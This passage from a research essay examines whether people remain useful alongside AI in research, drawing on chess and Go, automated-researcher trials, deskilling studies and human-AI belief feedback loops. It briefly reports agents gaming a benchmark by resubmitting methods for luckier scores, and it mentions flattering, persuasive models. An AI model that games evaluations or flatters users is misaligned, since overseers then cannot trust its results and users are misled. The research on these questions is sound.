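Qi and Wang's model shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. Their remedy is to correct people's beliefs about the AI, which would be difficult in a laboratory where the AI changes every few months.

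### Human and computer teams in chess

Chess has a much longer record of people working with machines that kept improving. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov proposed Advanced Chess, in which each player has a computer to help (Internet Chess Club, 2025). He played the first match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Kasparov had just beaten Topalov heavily without computers, but this match ended 3–3, according to ChessBase's *A history of cheating in chess (4)*. Topalov used his chess program well in defence, and much of Kasparov's usual advantage disappeared.

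*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) explains that the early division of labour made sense. The program, or engine, calculated tactics and checked for blunders, while the person supplied strategic judgement, long-range plans and moves worth examining. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that in "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, these teams, known as centaurs, beat both the best people and the best machines playing alone. The programs were already stronger than any person, so a weaker partner can sometimes add something.

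How people used the machine also mattered. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

As engines improved, they also took over more of the strategy. Kasparov later described the human role as "quality control", according to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024). *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* put the end of the human advantage at about 2013, which suggests that this role didn't last long either. In a comment that avturchin (2018) posted as *Gwern about centaurs*, Gwern predicted that any useful combination of person and machine would last at most ten years before the person became a liability.

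Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, still has human champions. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, an interview with a leading American player, maintains that people still work with their engines on opening research. (ChessBase sells a database of correspondence games.) But the results can't show how much people add, because most top games end in draws. Draws have also become more common in ordinary chess. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. If engines hardly ever make a losing mistake, a person who slightly improves one engine's play may never win a game because of it.

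Shoresh tested whether Leela, a chess engine that learned by playing itself, could gain anything from being paired with Maia, a program that imitates human players. He found a high potential for synergy because Maia, though weaker, sometimes had the better move. The hard part was recognising when, so he trained a network to do that without giving it any chess expertise. Such a team could use human chess knowledge without including a person.

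### How far research resembles chess

Another commenter discussing Gwern's prediction objected that one can't generalise so easily from games with complete information and a limited set of moves. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should then not have used centaurs to make general claims about working with machines. Both points seem fair. Anyone who counts chess in 2005 as evidence that such partnerships last must also count the evidence against this from chess after 2013.

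Chess suits machines unusually well because the rules never change, every game has a clear result, and an engine can easily play itself millions of times. A researcher has to choose a question as well as answer it, may wait months to learn whether the choice was good, and can't always tell even then. Chess is therefore weak evidence of how long people will remain useful in choosing research problems.

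It is a better guide to the parts of research that have a score, such as making a program run faster. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes a "dynamic complementarity boundary" between the tasks in which a person still improves the result and those the machine does at least as well alone. In research, the boundary could move at a different speed for each task. Amodei expects it to move quickly in software engineering, where he thinks the period in which engineers and AI together beat either alone may be "very brief", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*.

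### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on research questions that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike its training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results.

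The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' early ideas were much like the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them too soon, after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts but mixed them in with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims. A researcher who checked in after five hours and told the agent to use a bigger dataset might have changed the outcome, though nobody tested that.

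A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. Two papers are a small sample, though, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the question in their own way. The comparison was also uneven because the original authors had spent months on their papers. One of the paper's authors, Narayanan, had publicly argued that AI lacks human creativity. However, most of the twelve collaborators who made predictions beforehand were too pessimistic about the engineering.

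Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that people were still better than AI agents at open-ended research in mid-2026. In Vaccaro and colleagues' earlier data, human-AI pairs did best when the person was the stronger partner, so a researcher working with these agents could well have done better than either alone. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test such a pair.

### Research with a score

The same model did far better when people had already defined success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip and shared their scores.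 To stop the agents from merely learning the test, the researchers also checked the best methods on a test the agents had never seen.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150.

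The comparison favours the agents in two ways. People had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs after every result. The agents' winner was also the best of about 150 methods, compared with about four human ideas per problem. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how well a method works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

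Another part of the study comes closer to testing synergy. It compared 30 runs that started from a human idea, which the agents could later abandon, with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced person's opening suggestion added nothing measurable, even though the agents' methods varied little. On the problem of models agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of their methods relied on the same basic technique. This gives some support to Salvaggio's worry that AI converges on a few ideas, but the scores still rose.

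People had still chosen the problems and the tests. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Narayanan predicts that people's work will shift from building AI to evaluating it, and this study fits his prediction. But the study doesn't show that people will keep doing the evaluation, because the researchers didn't ask the agents to design the tests.

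How much people add to AI research therefore depends on how much of that research can be scored. Kirgis and colleagues say nobody knows how much progress at leading companies comes from open-ended research. If Clark is right that most progress comes from engineering, AI could soon do most of the work better without people. People would then add something mainly by choosing a new direction or deciding what to measure.

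### Why a weaker partner can still be worth employing

A person can be worse than AI at every task and still increase what a laboratory produces. Economists call the reason comparative advantage. Suppose every experiment needs one review, and an AI agent and a person work at these rates, with equal quality:

| | Experiments per hour | Reviews per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 10 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 12 |

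A laboratory has 30 hours of AI work available each day. Without people, the AI spends 20 hours on experiments and 10 on reviews, and completes 200 reviewed experiments. If people add ten hours of reviewing, they complete 120 reviews. The AI then needs only six hours for the remaining reviews and has 24 left for experiments, so the total rises to 240.

The AI is better at both jobs, but its lead is tenfold in experiments and less than twofold in reviews, so people free the most AI time by reviewing. If they ran experiments instead, the total would rise only to about 207.

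This kind of gain comes entirely from the shortage of AI time. The AI's reviews are just as good as the person's, so the gain isn't synergy in the sense of better answers. It can disappear in several ways.

One is the time the AI spends working with people. It needs three minutes to review an experiment itself. If it needs five minutes to explain one to a person, the 120 human reviews use up ten hours of AI time to save six, and the total falls to about 173, which is lower than with no people at all. Mistakes that people miss and time spent waiting for their reviews would lower it further. Benzell and Fradkin discuss the common comparison between people facing advanced AI and ants facing people in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Some argue that even ants would be worth trading with, because human time is limited. But ants could already do useful jobs for people,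 such as cleaning inside narrow pipes, and nobody employs them because nobody can explain the job to them.

Cheap computing also makes the gain less important. If the laboratory can afford 3,000 hours of AI work a day instead of 30, the AI alone completes 20,000 reviewed experiments. People still add 40, but that raises the total by 0.2% instead of 20%. If the laboratory has plenty of AI agents but too few chips for experiments, freeing an agent's time may add nothing.

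The price of AI work also limits what people can earn. In the example, an hour of human reviewing saves 36 minutes of AI time. That saving is worth $60 if AI work costs $100 an hour, but only $2.40 at the $4 an hour that Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid. Chess shows how quickly a price can fall. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov jokingly called Deep Blue a $10 million alarm clock and wrote that a $50 home program could crush most grandmasters.

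### Restrepo's economy after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means that computing power can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which isn't.

As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may stay with people, because computing power is more useful elsewhere. Wages move towards the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, as in the $60 example. They needn't fall to zero, and could be high for work that takes a lot of computing to reproduce. But growth now comes from computing power, which can keep expanding in a way the supply of workers can't, so workers' share of national income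 falls towards zero.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo's model for defining AGI in economic terms, but note that its predictions are about a world with abundant computing power. Restrepo's results describe where such an economy ends up but don't predict when AI will be able to do all valuable work. As long as it can't, people's share of the bottleneck work remains valuable, and could become more valuable as the other work speeds up.

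Restrepo also thinks much of today's work may never be automated because it isn't essential for future growth, Fortune (2026) reports. AI research is presumably bottleneck work, so in his model AI would take it over. People could then still have jobs, perhaps in hotels or sport, while AI improved without them.

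## Does working with AI make people more capable or less

People can stay useful in the loop for longer if AI makes them better at their own share of the work. In the earlier example with two actors, whether the loop continued or stalled depended on how much people gained from AI. People's performance while using AI is a poor measure of that gain, because they may do no better than before once they stop using it.

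To measure what people have gained from working with AI, researchers have to test them without it and compare their scores with those of a group that never had it. They need the comparison group because people also improve through practice. Someone whose score rises by 10 points over a month with AI is worse off if it would have risen by 20 without AI.

### Taking the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) used this design in online experiments with 1,222 people. In the first experiment, everyone worked on 12 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the answers already loaded. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and both groups tried the same three new problems alone. People who had used the AI solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for the others. They also skipped 20% of the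 problems, while the others skipped 11%, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass that test by asking it for answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. In a second experiment, they screened people before they saw the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was now small enough to be due to chance.

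The loss is real but modest, and because the test came only minutes after people had used the AI, it doesn't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

### Go players after AlphaGo

The best evidence that working with AI can make people more capable comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs followed in 2017. Professionals can study with such programs but play their tournament games without them, so each game tests what they can do alone.

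Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. The program KataGo chose its own move in each position and estimated how much lower the player's chance of winning was after the actual move than after KataGo's choice. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply. After AI Go programs arrived, the loss from a typical familiar move was about 0.6 percentage points smaller. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains could add up to roughly 18 percentage points against an opponent who hadn't improved.

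Players also became more inventive. Shin and colleagues found that the first move to create a sequence nobody had played before began to come earlier in the game. Such moves used to be about 0.6 points worse than familiar ones, but the difference has since fallen to about 0.1 points.

The players seem to have done more than memorise what the programs do. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players also got better at replying to opponents who had just departed from the program's best line, where a memorised sequence would not help.

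No group of professionals went without the programs, so Shin and colleagues could only compare play before and after the programs arrived. Still, a sudden jump after 66 flat years is hard to explain without them. Using KataGo to judge play may exaggerate the improvement somewhat, since it will tend to give higher scores to players who adopt the style of Go programs.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

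Go players had to work out for themselves why the programs' moves were good. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract a program's ideas and teach them directly. They used AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing itself.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that went with particular kinds of plan. They kept those that contained something absent from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. They collected chess positions that illustrated the idea behind each pattern and gave them to four grandmasters as puzzles. The grandmasters tried one set, studied AlphaZero's calculations for it, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

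Together, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and in 24 of 52 in a second set after it. One grandmaster improved from 0 to 5 out of 12, while another improved only from 6 to 7 out of 16. No comparison group tried both sets without the lesson, so the second set may have been easier. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's.

The lesson on giving up material to gain space when the king is less safe than usual didn't get across. A grandmaster who had found the right move in one such puzzle before the lesson chose a different move from AlphaZero's in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn to put the king's safety first and might need more examples to overcome the habit. Lessons also can't pass on the part of AlphaZero's strength that comes from calculating far more than a person can.

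### Tutors that give hints and tutors that give answers

Most people who learn from AI ask a chatbot for help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help at all. Those with ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, and those with no help by less than 2%. The human tutors' hints produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could be due to chance.

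AI can also coach people in skills that have no single right answer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large effect. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class.

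The design of the tutor can reverse the result. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, about 50 classes had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions from teachers to guide students with hints rather than simply give them the answer.

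Students using GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group on the practice problems, but 17% lower on the exam that followed, which they took without AI. Bastani and colleagues think the students had used the AI as a "crutch". GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss. Both versions ran on the same model, so the result is good evidence that how an AI helps can matter more than how capable it is.

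### Programmers learning a new tool

The trial most relevant to mutual augmentation is reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) by Shen and Tamkin, two researchers connected with Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding faults. These are the skills a person needs to check AI-written code.

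The group with AI scored 17% lower and was not significantly faster. Some people spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched all the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 | 86% |
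| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 | 65% |
| Handed over the whole task | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began alone and relied on it more and more | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix the faults repeatedly | 31 | 24% |

The people who had the AI write the code and then studied it took only about 23% longer than those who handed over everything, and they scored more than twice as high. If that held generally, learning while using AI would take little extra time. But only 26 people had the AI, so just a handful took each approach, and they chose it themselves. The more curious programmers may have asked more questions and would perhaps have done well anyway.

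The trial lasted about an hour and measured a failure to learn something new rather than the loss of an existing skill. A programmer who already knew Trio might have handed the same tasks to AI without harm.

### The essay-writing study

The best-known evidence that AI makes people less capable is weaker. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna's team called this "cognitive debt". *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) adds that ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, but only 18 of the 54 people took part in that session.

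Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the MIT study for its small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in its reported results and a lack of detail about its procedures. They also question whether others could reproduce the analysis. Even flawless recordings wouldn't settle whether working with AI makes people less capable, because a person whose brain is less active while a machine writes hasn't necessarily become a worse writer.

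### Doctors who lose their assistant

Medicine offers evidence about experienced people over longer periods. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at several Polish centres. According to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 1,443 procedures done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% afterwards.

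*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists important weaknesses in the study. The patients seen before and after doctors started using AI differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Doctors who had lost skill would also be expected to find fewer adenomas per procedure and fewer advanced growths, but neither measure fell significantly.

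A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, report how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
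| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the benefit to last, but after adjusting for differences between patients, they found almost no change between the periods before and after these doctors had the software. They found no significant loss of skill in either group. But some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a moderate gain or loss.

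Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. The doctors in Budzyń's study were still using AI in some of their other procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Perhaps people pay less attention when they are used to having help and recover once it has gone. If so, researchers at an AI company might not recover, because they never stop using AI.

### Months and years of use

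Longer studies of students mostly point to losses, though none isolates the effect of AI as well as a short experiment can. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose, but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance exams. Students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who adopted it may have differed in other ways.

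*PAUSE* describes a study of ten years of records from a teaching program, with 3.2 million answers and other interactions. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can solve, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. A general decline in students' effort is a less likely explanation, because it should have affected all kinds of problem.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times. The share who considered AI normal for regular work rose from 19% to 65%, while confidence in checking answers fell even on simple problems. The drop in confidence is weak evidence about skill, because people can lose confidence by noticing errors they used to miss.

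### What separates the gains from the losses

In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems without AI, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who hadn't been given AI. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but participants chose for themselves whether to ask for answers or hints. Bastani and colleagues' experiment used random assignment, so it is better evidence that hints do less harm.

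However, hints don't guarantee a gain over other ways of learning. ChatGPT's hints clearly beat no help, but GPT Tutor roughly matched a textbook, and the people in Liu's study who asked for hints did about as well as those who saw the solution after each mistake. An AI tutor has to improve on the other ways of learning available, which for a researcher at a leading laboratory include asking expert colleagues.

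People also seem to need to attempt the task themselves. A Go professional plays a game and then compares her moves with the program's, and the grandmasters chose a move before they saw AlphaZero's. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. This is worrying because AI keeps getting cheaper and faster. The study concludes that how much people still think for themselves matters more than whether they use AI.

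People can learn from an AI only what it conveys in a form they can follow. The grandmasters could see from AlphaZero's calculations why a move worked. The colonoscopy software marked a spot without explaining what made it suspicious, and the doctors did no better after it was gone. If AI systems come to design new models by methods that nobody can explain in human terms, researchers, like the doctors, will learn little from them.

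Motives probably matter too. Go professionals earn their living by playing without AI, so they have a strong reason to learn from it. A researcher's employer rewards what she produces with AI, and she may never have to work without it. Taking the time to learn often slows her work in the short term.

### If nobody does the junior work

Some lost skills don't matter. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering a language's exact syntax will become less important for programmers as AI improves. Losing the ability to read code and notice errors is more serious, because somebody has to check the AI's work. Programmers have traditionally built that ability as juniors by writing simple code and fixing their own mistakes, which are among the first tasks AI takes over.

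Managers may not notice the problem, because juniors' output can rise even if they aren't becoming experts. Shen and Tamkin cite several studies in which AI raised the output of less experienced workers the most. Medical educators have started to use the term "never-skilling" for failing to develop skills in the first place, as opposed to losing them.

The shortage would also appear late. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 experts, each trains for five years as a junior and then works for 25, so 40 retire each year and 40 juniors replace them. If the field stops hiring juniors, the number of experts stays the same for five years because those already in training replace the ones who retire. It then falls by 40 a year, reaching 800 ten years after hiring stopped. If a new generation of AI arrives every six months, ten generations will come out before the decline begins, and reversing it would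 take another five years because new juniors have to be trained. A single laboratory has little reason to prevent this, since it pays for the training and a competitor can then hire the expert.

The field might manage with 800 experts if AI makes each of them more productive. Young researchers might also learn faster, because they can run experiments that only senior staff once had the resources for. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that a large body of research on earlier technologies gives little reason to expect people to become less able. Laboratories could have juniors attempt tasks before seeing the AI's solution, and accept the lost time as part of training. People can become experts by practising something a machine already does better, as Go players do. But practice takes more resources for young researchers than for Go players, and the results take longer to see.

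A team can also lose understanding even if each member keeps their skills. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses "cognitive debt" to mean a team's shrinking shared knowledge of its own system. If a model wrote most of a team's training software and nobody on the team has read it closely, even ten excellent engineers may be unable to explain why it behaves as it does.

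### How strong the channel looks

Working with AI can make individuals more capable, but simply using it to finish their work isn't enough. Trials that measured performance without AI found gains mostly when people practised and the AI guided or corrected them. When the AI gave them finished answers, they usually learned less than people who didn't use it. Losses were found mainly in students and people learning something new. It is much less certain whether experienced people lose skills they already have, because the two colonoscopy studies disagree.

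The evidence about whole professions is more limited. Go professionals clearly improved, but they are unusually motivated and their game has fixed rules. No comparable study covers AI researchers. If most of them use AI to get finished work, as most people in Liu's experiment did, AI may be adding little to their own abilities even as it speeds up their laboratories' work. The effect of AI on people in the earlier two-actor example would then be closer to 0.2, where the loop stalled, than to 0.5, where it kept going.

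The loop depends on how the effect changes from one generation of AI to the next, and none of these studies measures that. Even the Go study only compares human play before and after superhuman programs appeared. It doesn't measure how much each better program improved human play. Go also lacks the half of the loop in which people improve the AI, because programs that learn by playing themselves don't need the professionals' new ideas.

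A direct test would count how many hidden faults the same researchers could find in AI-written experiments, without help, after each new model came out. It would also need similar researchers who had never used AI for comparison, and METR has already had trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI on even some of their tasks.

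## Do human and AI aims and beliefs drift apart

People pick up beliefs and preferences from AI, as well as skills. A researcher who often asks a model which of her ideas looks best may come to share its taste in ideas, and a voter who asks it about rent control may come to share its opinion. Neither has become less able, but developers will train later models partly on what people like them write and approve, so the cycle can keep raising ability while aims and beliefs drift. This can happen even if people and AI continue to agree, because they can drift together away from the truth or from what people would want on reflection.

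### How a belief goes round the loop

The cycle has four steps:

1. Developers train a model on text that people wrote, then adjust it towards answers that people rate highly.
2. People use the model and adopt some of its beliefs and preferences.
3. They write new text and rate new answers with those beliefs and preferences in mind.
4. Developers train the next model on the new text and ratings.

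People and AI models can reinforce a shared belief without anyone checking it against the facts. Suppose a researcher thinks, because of one small experiment, that a training method has a 60% chance of working. A model trained on her notes learns to give the same figure. She forgets that the figure came from her notes and counts it as a second, independent experiment, which raises her estimate to 69%. The next model learns the new figure from her, and repeating the mistake raises her estimate to 84%, and then to 96% with the model after that. She and the model now agree that the method will almost certainly work, but their agreement doesn't confirm it, because all their evidence is still one small experiment.

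Preferences can pass back and forth between people and AI in the same way, and there may be no experiment that could correct them. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that flattering answers can make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel, yet increase their trust in the AI and their preference for it. Developers who train on such preferences will get a more flattering model, even if most users would reject flattery once they saw its effects on them.

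### A small bias that grows

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these answers. New people then gave their own answers, saw the network's and could change theirs. A parallel chain used only people.

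| | Share of sets judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53% |
| AI trained on the first group's answers | 65% |
| New people working with that AI, by the last round | 61% |
| People shown the first group's answers | 55% |
| New people working with those people's answers, on average | 51% |

The new participants had shown almost no bias before they used the AI. The 61% counts only the answers they gave before seeing the AI's answer for the same faces, so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying its answers.

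The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When a network can't predict individual answers well, it scores better by favouring the more common one. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and it then judged every set "more sad". When they trained it on correct answers with the same slight tilt, its own tilt stayed at 3 percentage points. If this holds more widely, training will exaggerate people's leanings most on questions where their judgements are inconsistent, which probably include what makes a research idea promising.

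People also gave the AI more weight than they gave each other, changing their answer in 33% of disagreements with it and 11% of disagreements with another person. Some of this came from whether the answers were labelled as an AI's or a person's. The new group's bias grew to about 55% when the researchers presented people's answers as an AI's, and it grew by about as much when they presented the AI as a person.

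In another experiment, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. One algorithm always gave the correct answer, and another gave answers about 25 points too high. People became more accurate after working with the first and more biased after working with the second. The two had equally large effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

The faces experiment ran the loop only once, because nobody trained a second network on the new group's answers. Glickman and Sharot also didn't test whether the bias lasted once the AI was gone. The first group had largely lost their own bias with practice, so the new group might have done the same.

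### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study what many turns of the cycle could do. In the model, one AI and many people try to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every person takes a new, imperfect measurement. The AI pools everyone's beliefs into an estimate and sends it back, and each person combines it with their own measurements. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs.

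Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight the AI gives each person's belief and *b* the weight each person gives the AI's, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group settles on a false value if

$$n \times a \times b > 1$$

and on the truth otherwise. With 100 people, *a* and *b* only have to be slightly above 0.1. The threshold works like the one for loop strength, but the loop amplifies confidence instead of ability. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, while old ones count for more each time they go round. The earliest measurements end up with nearly all the weight, and their errors become permanent.

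Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in. Fact-checking and abilities that AI gains without learning from people also work against it. Lock-in depends on nobody noticing that the evidence is circular. Someone who knew how much of the AI's estimate came from people like her could discount the estimate accordingly.

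They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert that summarised the group's opinions and sent the summary back. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court, and the average opinion on it moved from near the middle of the scale to about 0.9 out of 1. But language models told to trust an expert may behave quite differently from people, and the simulated people received no new evidence.

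Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, mainly on morality, politics and religion. The variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

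Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They don't know why the drops occurred, or whether OpenAI trained its models on these conversations. The variety of topics people ask about is also an indirect measure of what they believe, since someone who starts asking an AI only about tax law may still have the same politics.

### Persuasion by volume

For the loop to have much effect, AI has to change what people think. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well it does this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others. People rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

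Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did. The AI systems shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Forty-three of the debaters then had eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they improved by only 1 point, which could be chance. Go professionals had gained much more from studying a stronger program.

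The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a debater's speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

The total number of those claims predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate ones did. How strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. False beliefs can therefore enter the loop about as easily as true ones, and users' approval won't reliably filter them out.

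But most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation with AI does little lasting damage to a person's judgement, but daily use may reinforce new beliefs before they fade. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade, which most users don't do.

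### When AI makes beliefs more accurate

The same influence can correct mistakes. People who worked with Glickman and Sharot's accurate algorithm got better at making their own judgements before seeing its answer, and they kept improving over five rounds. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Go professionals made better and more inventive moves after superhuman programs arrived, whereas lock-in would have made their play more alike.

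These results are good evidence that learning from AI doesn't have to make beliefs worse, but they don't show that the loop corrects itself. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. In the Hackenburg study itself, some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

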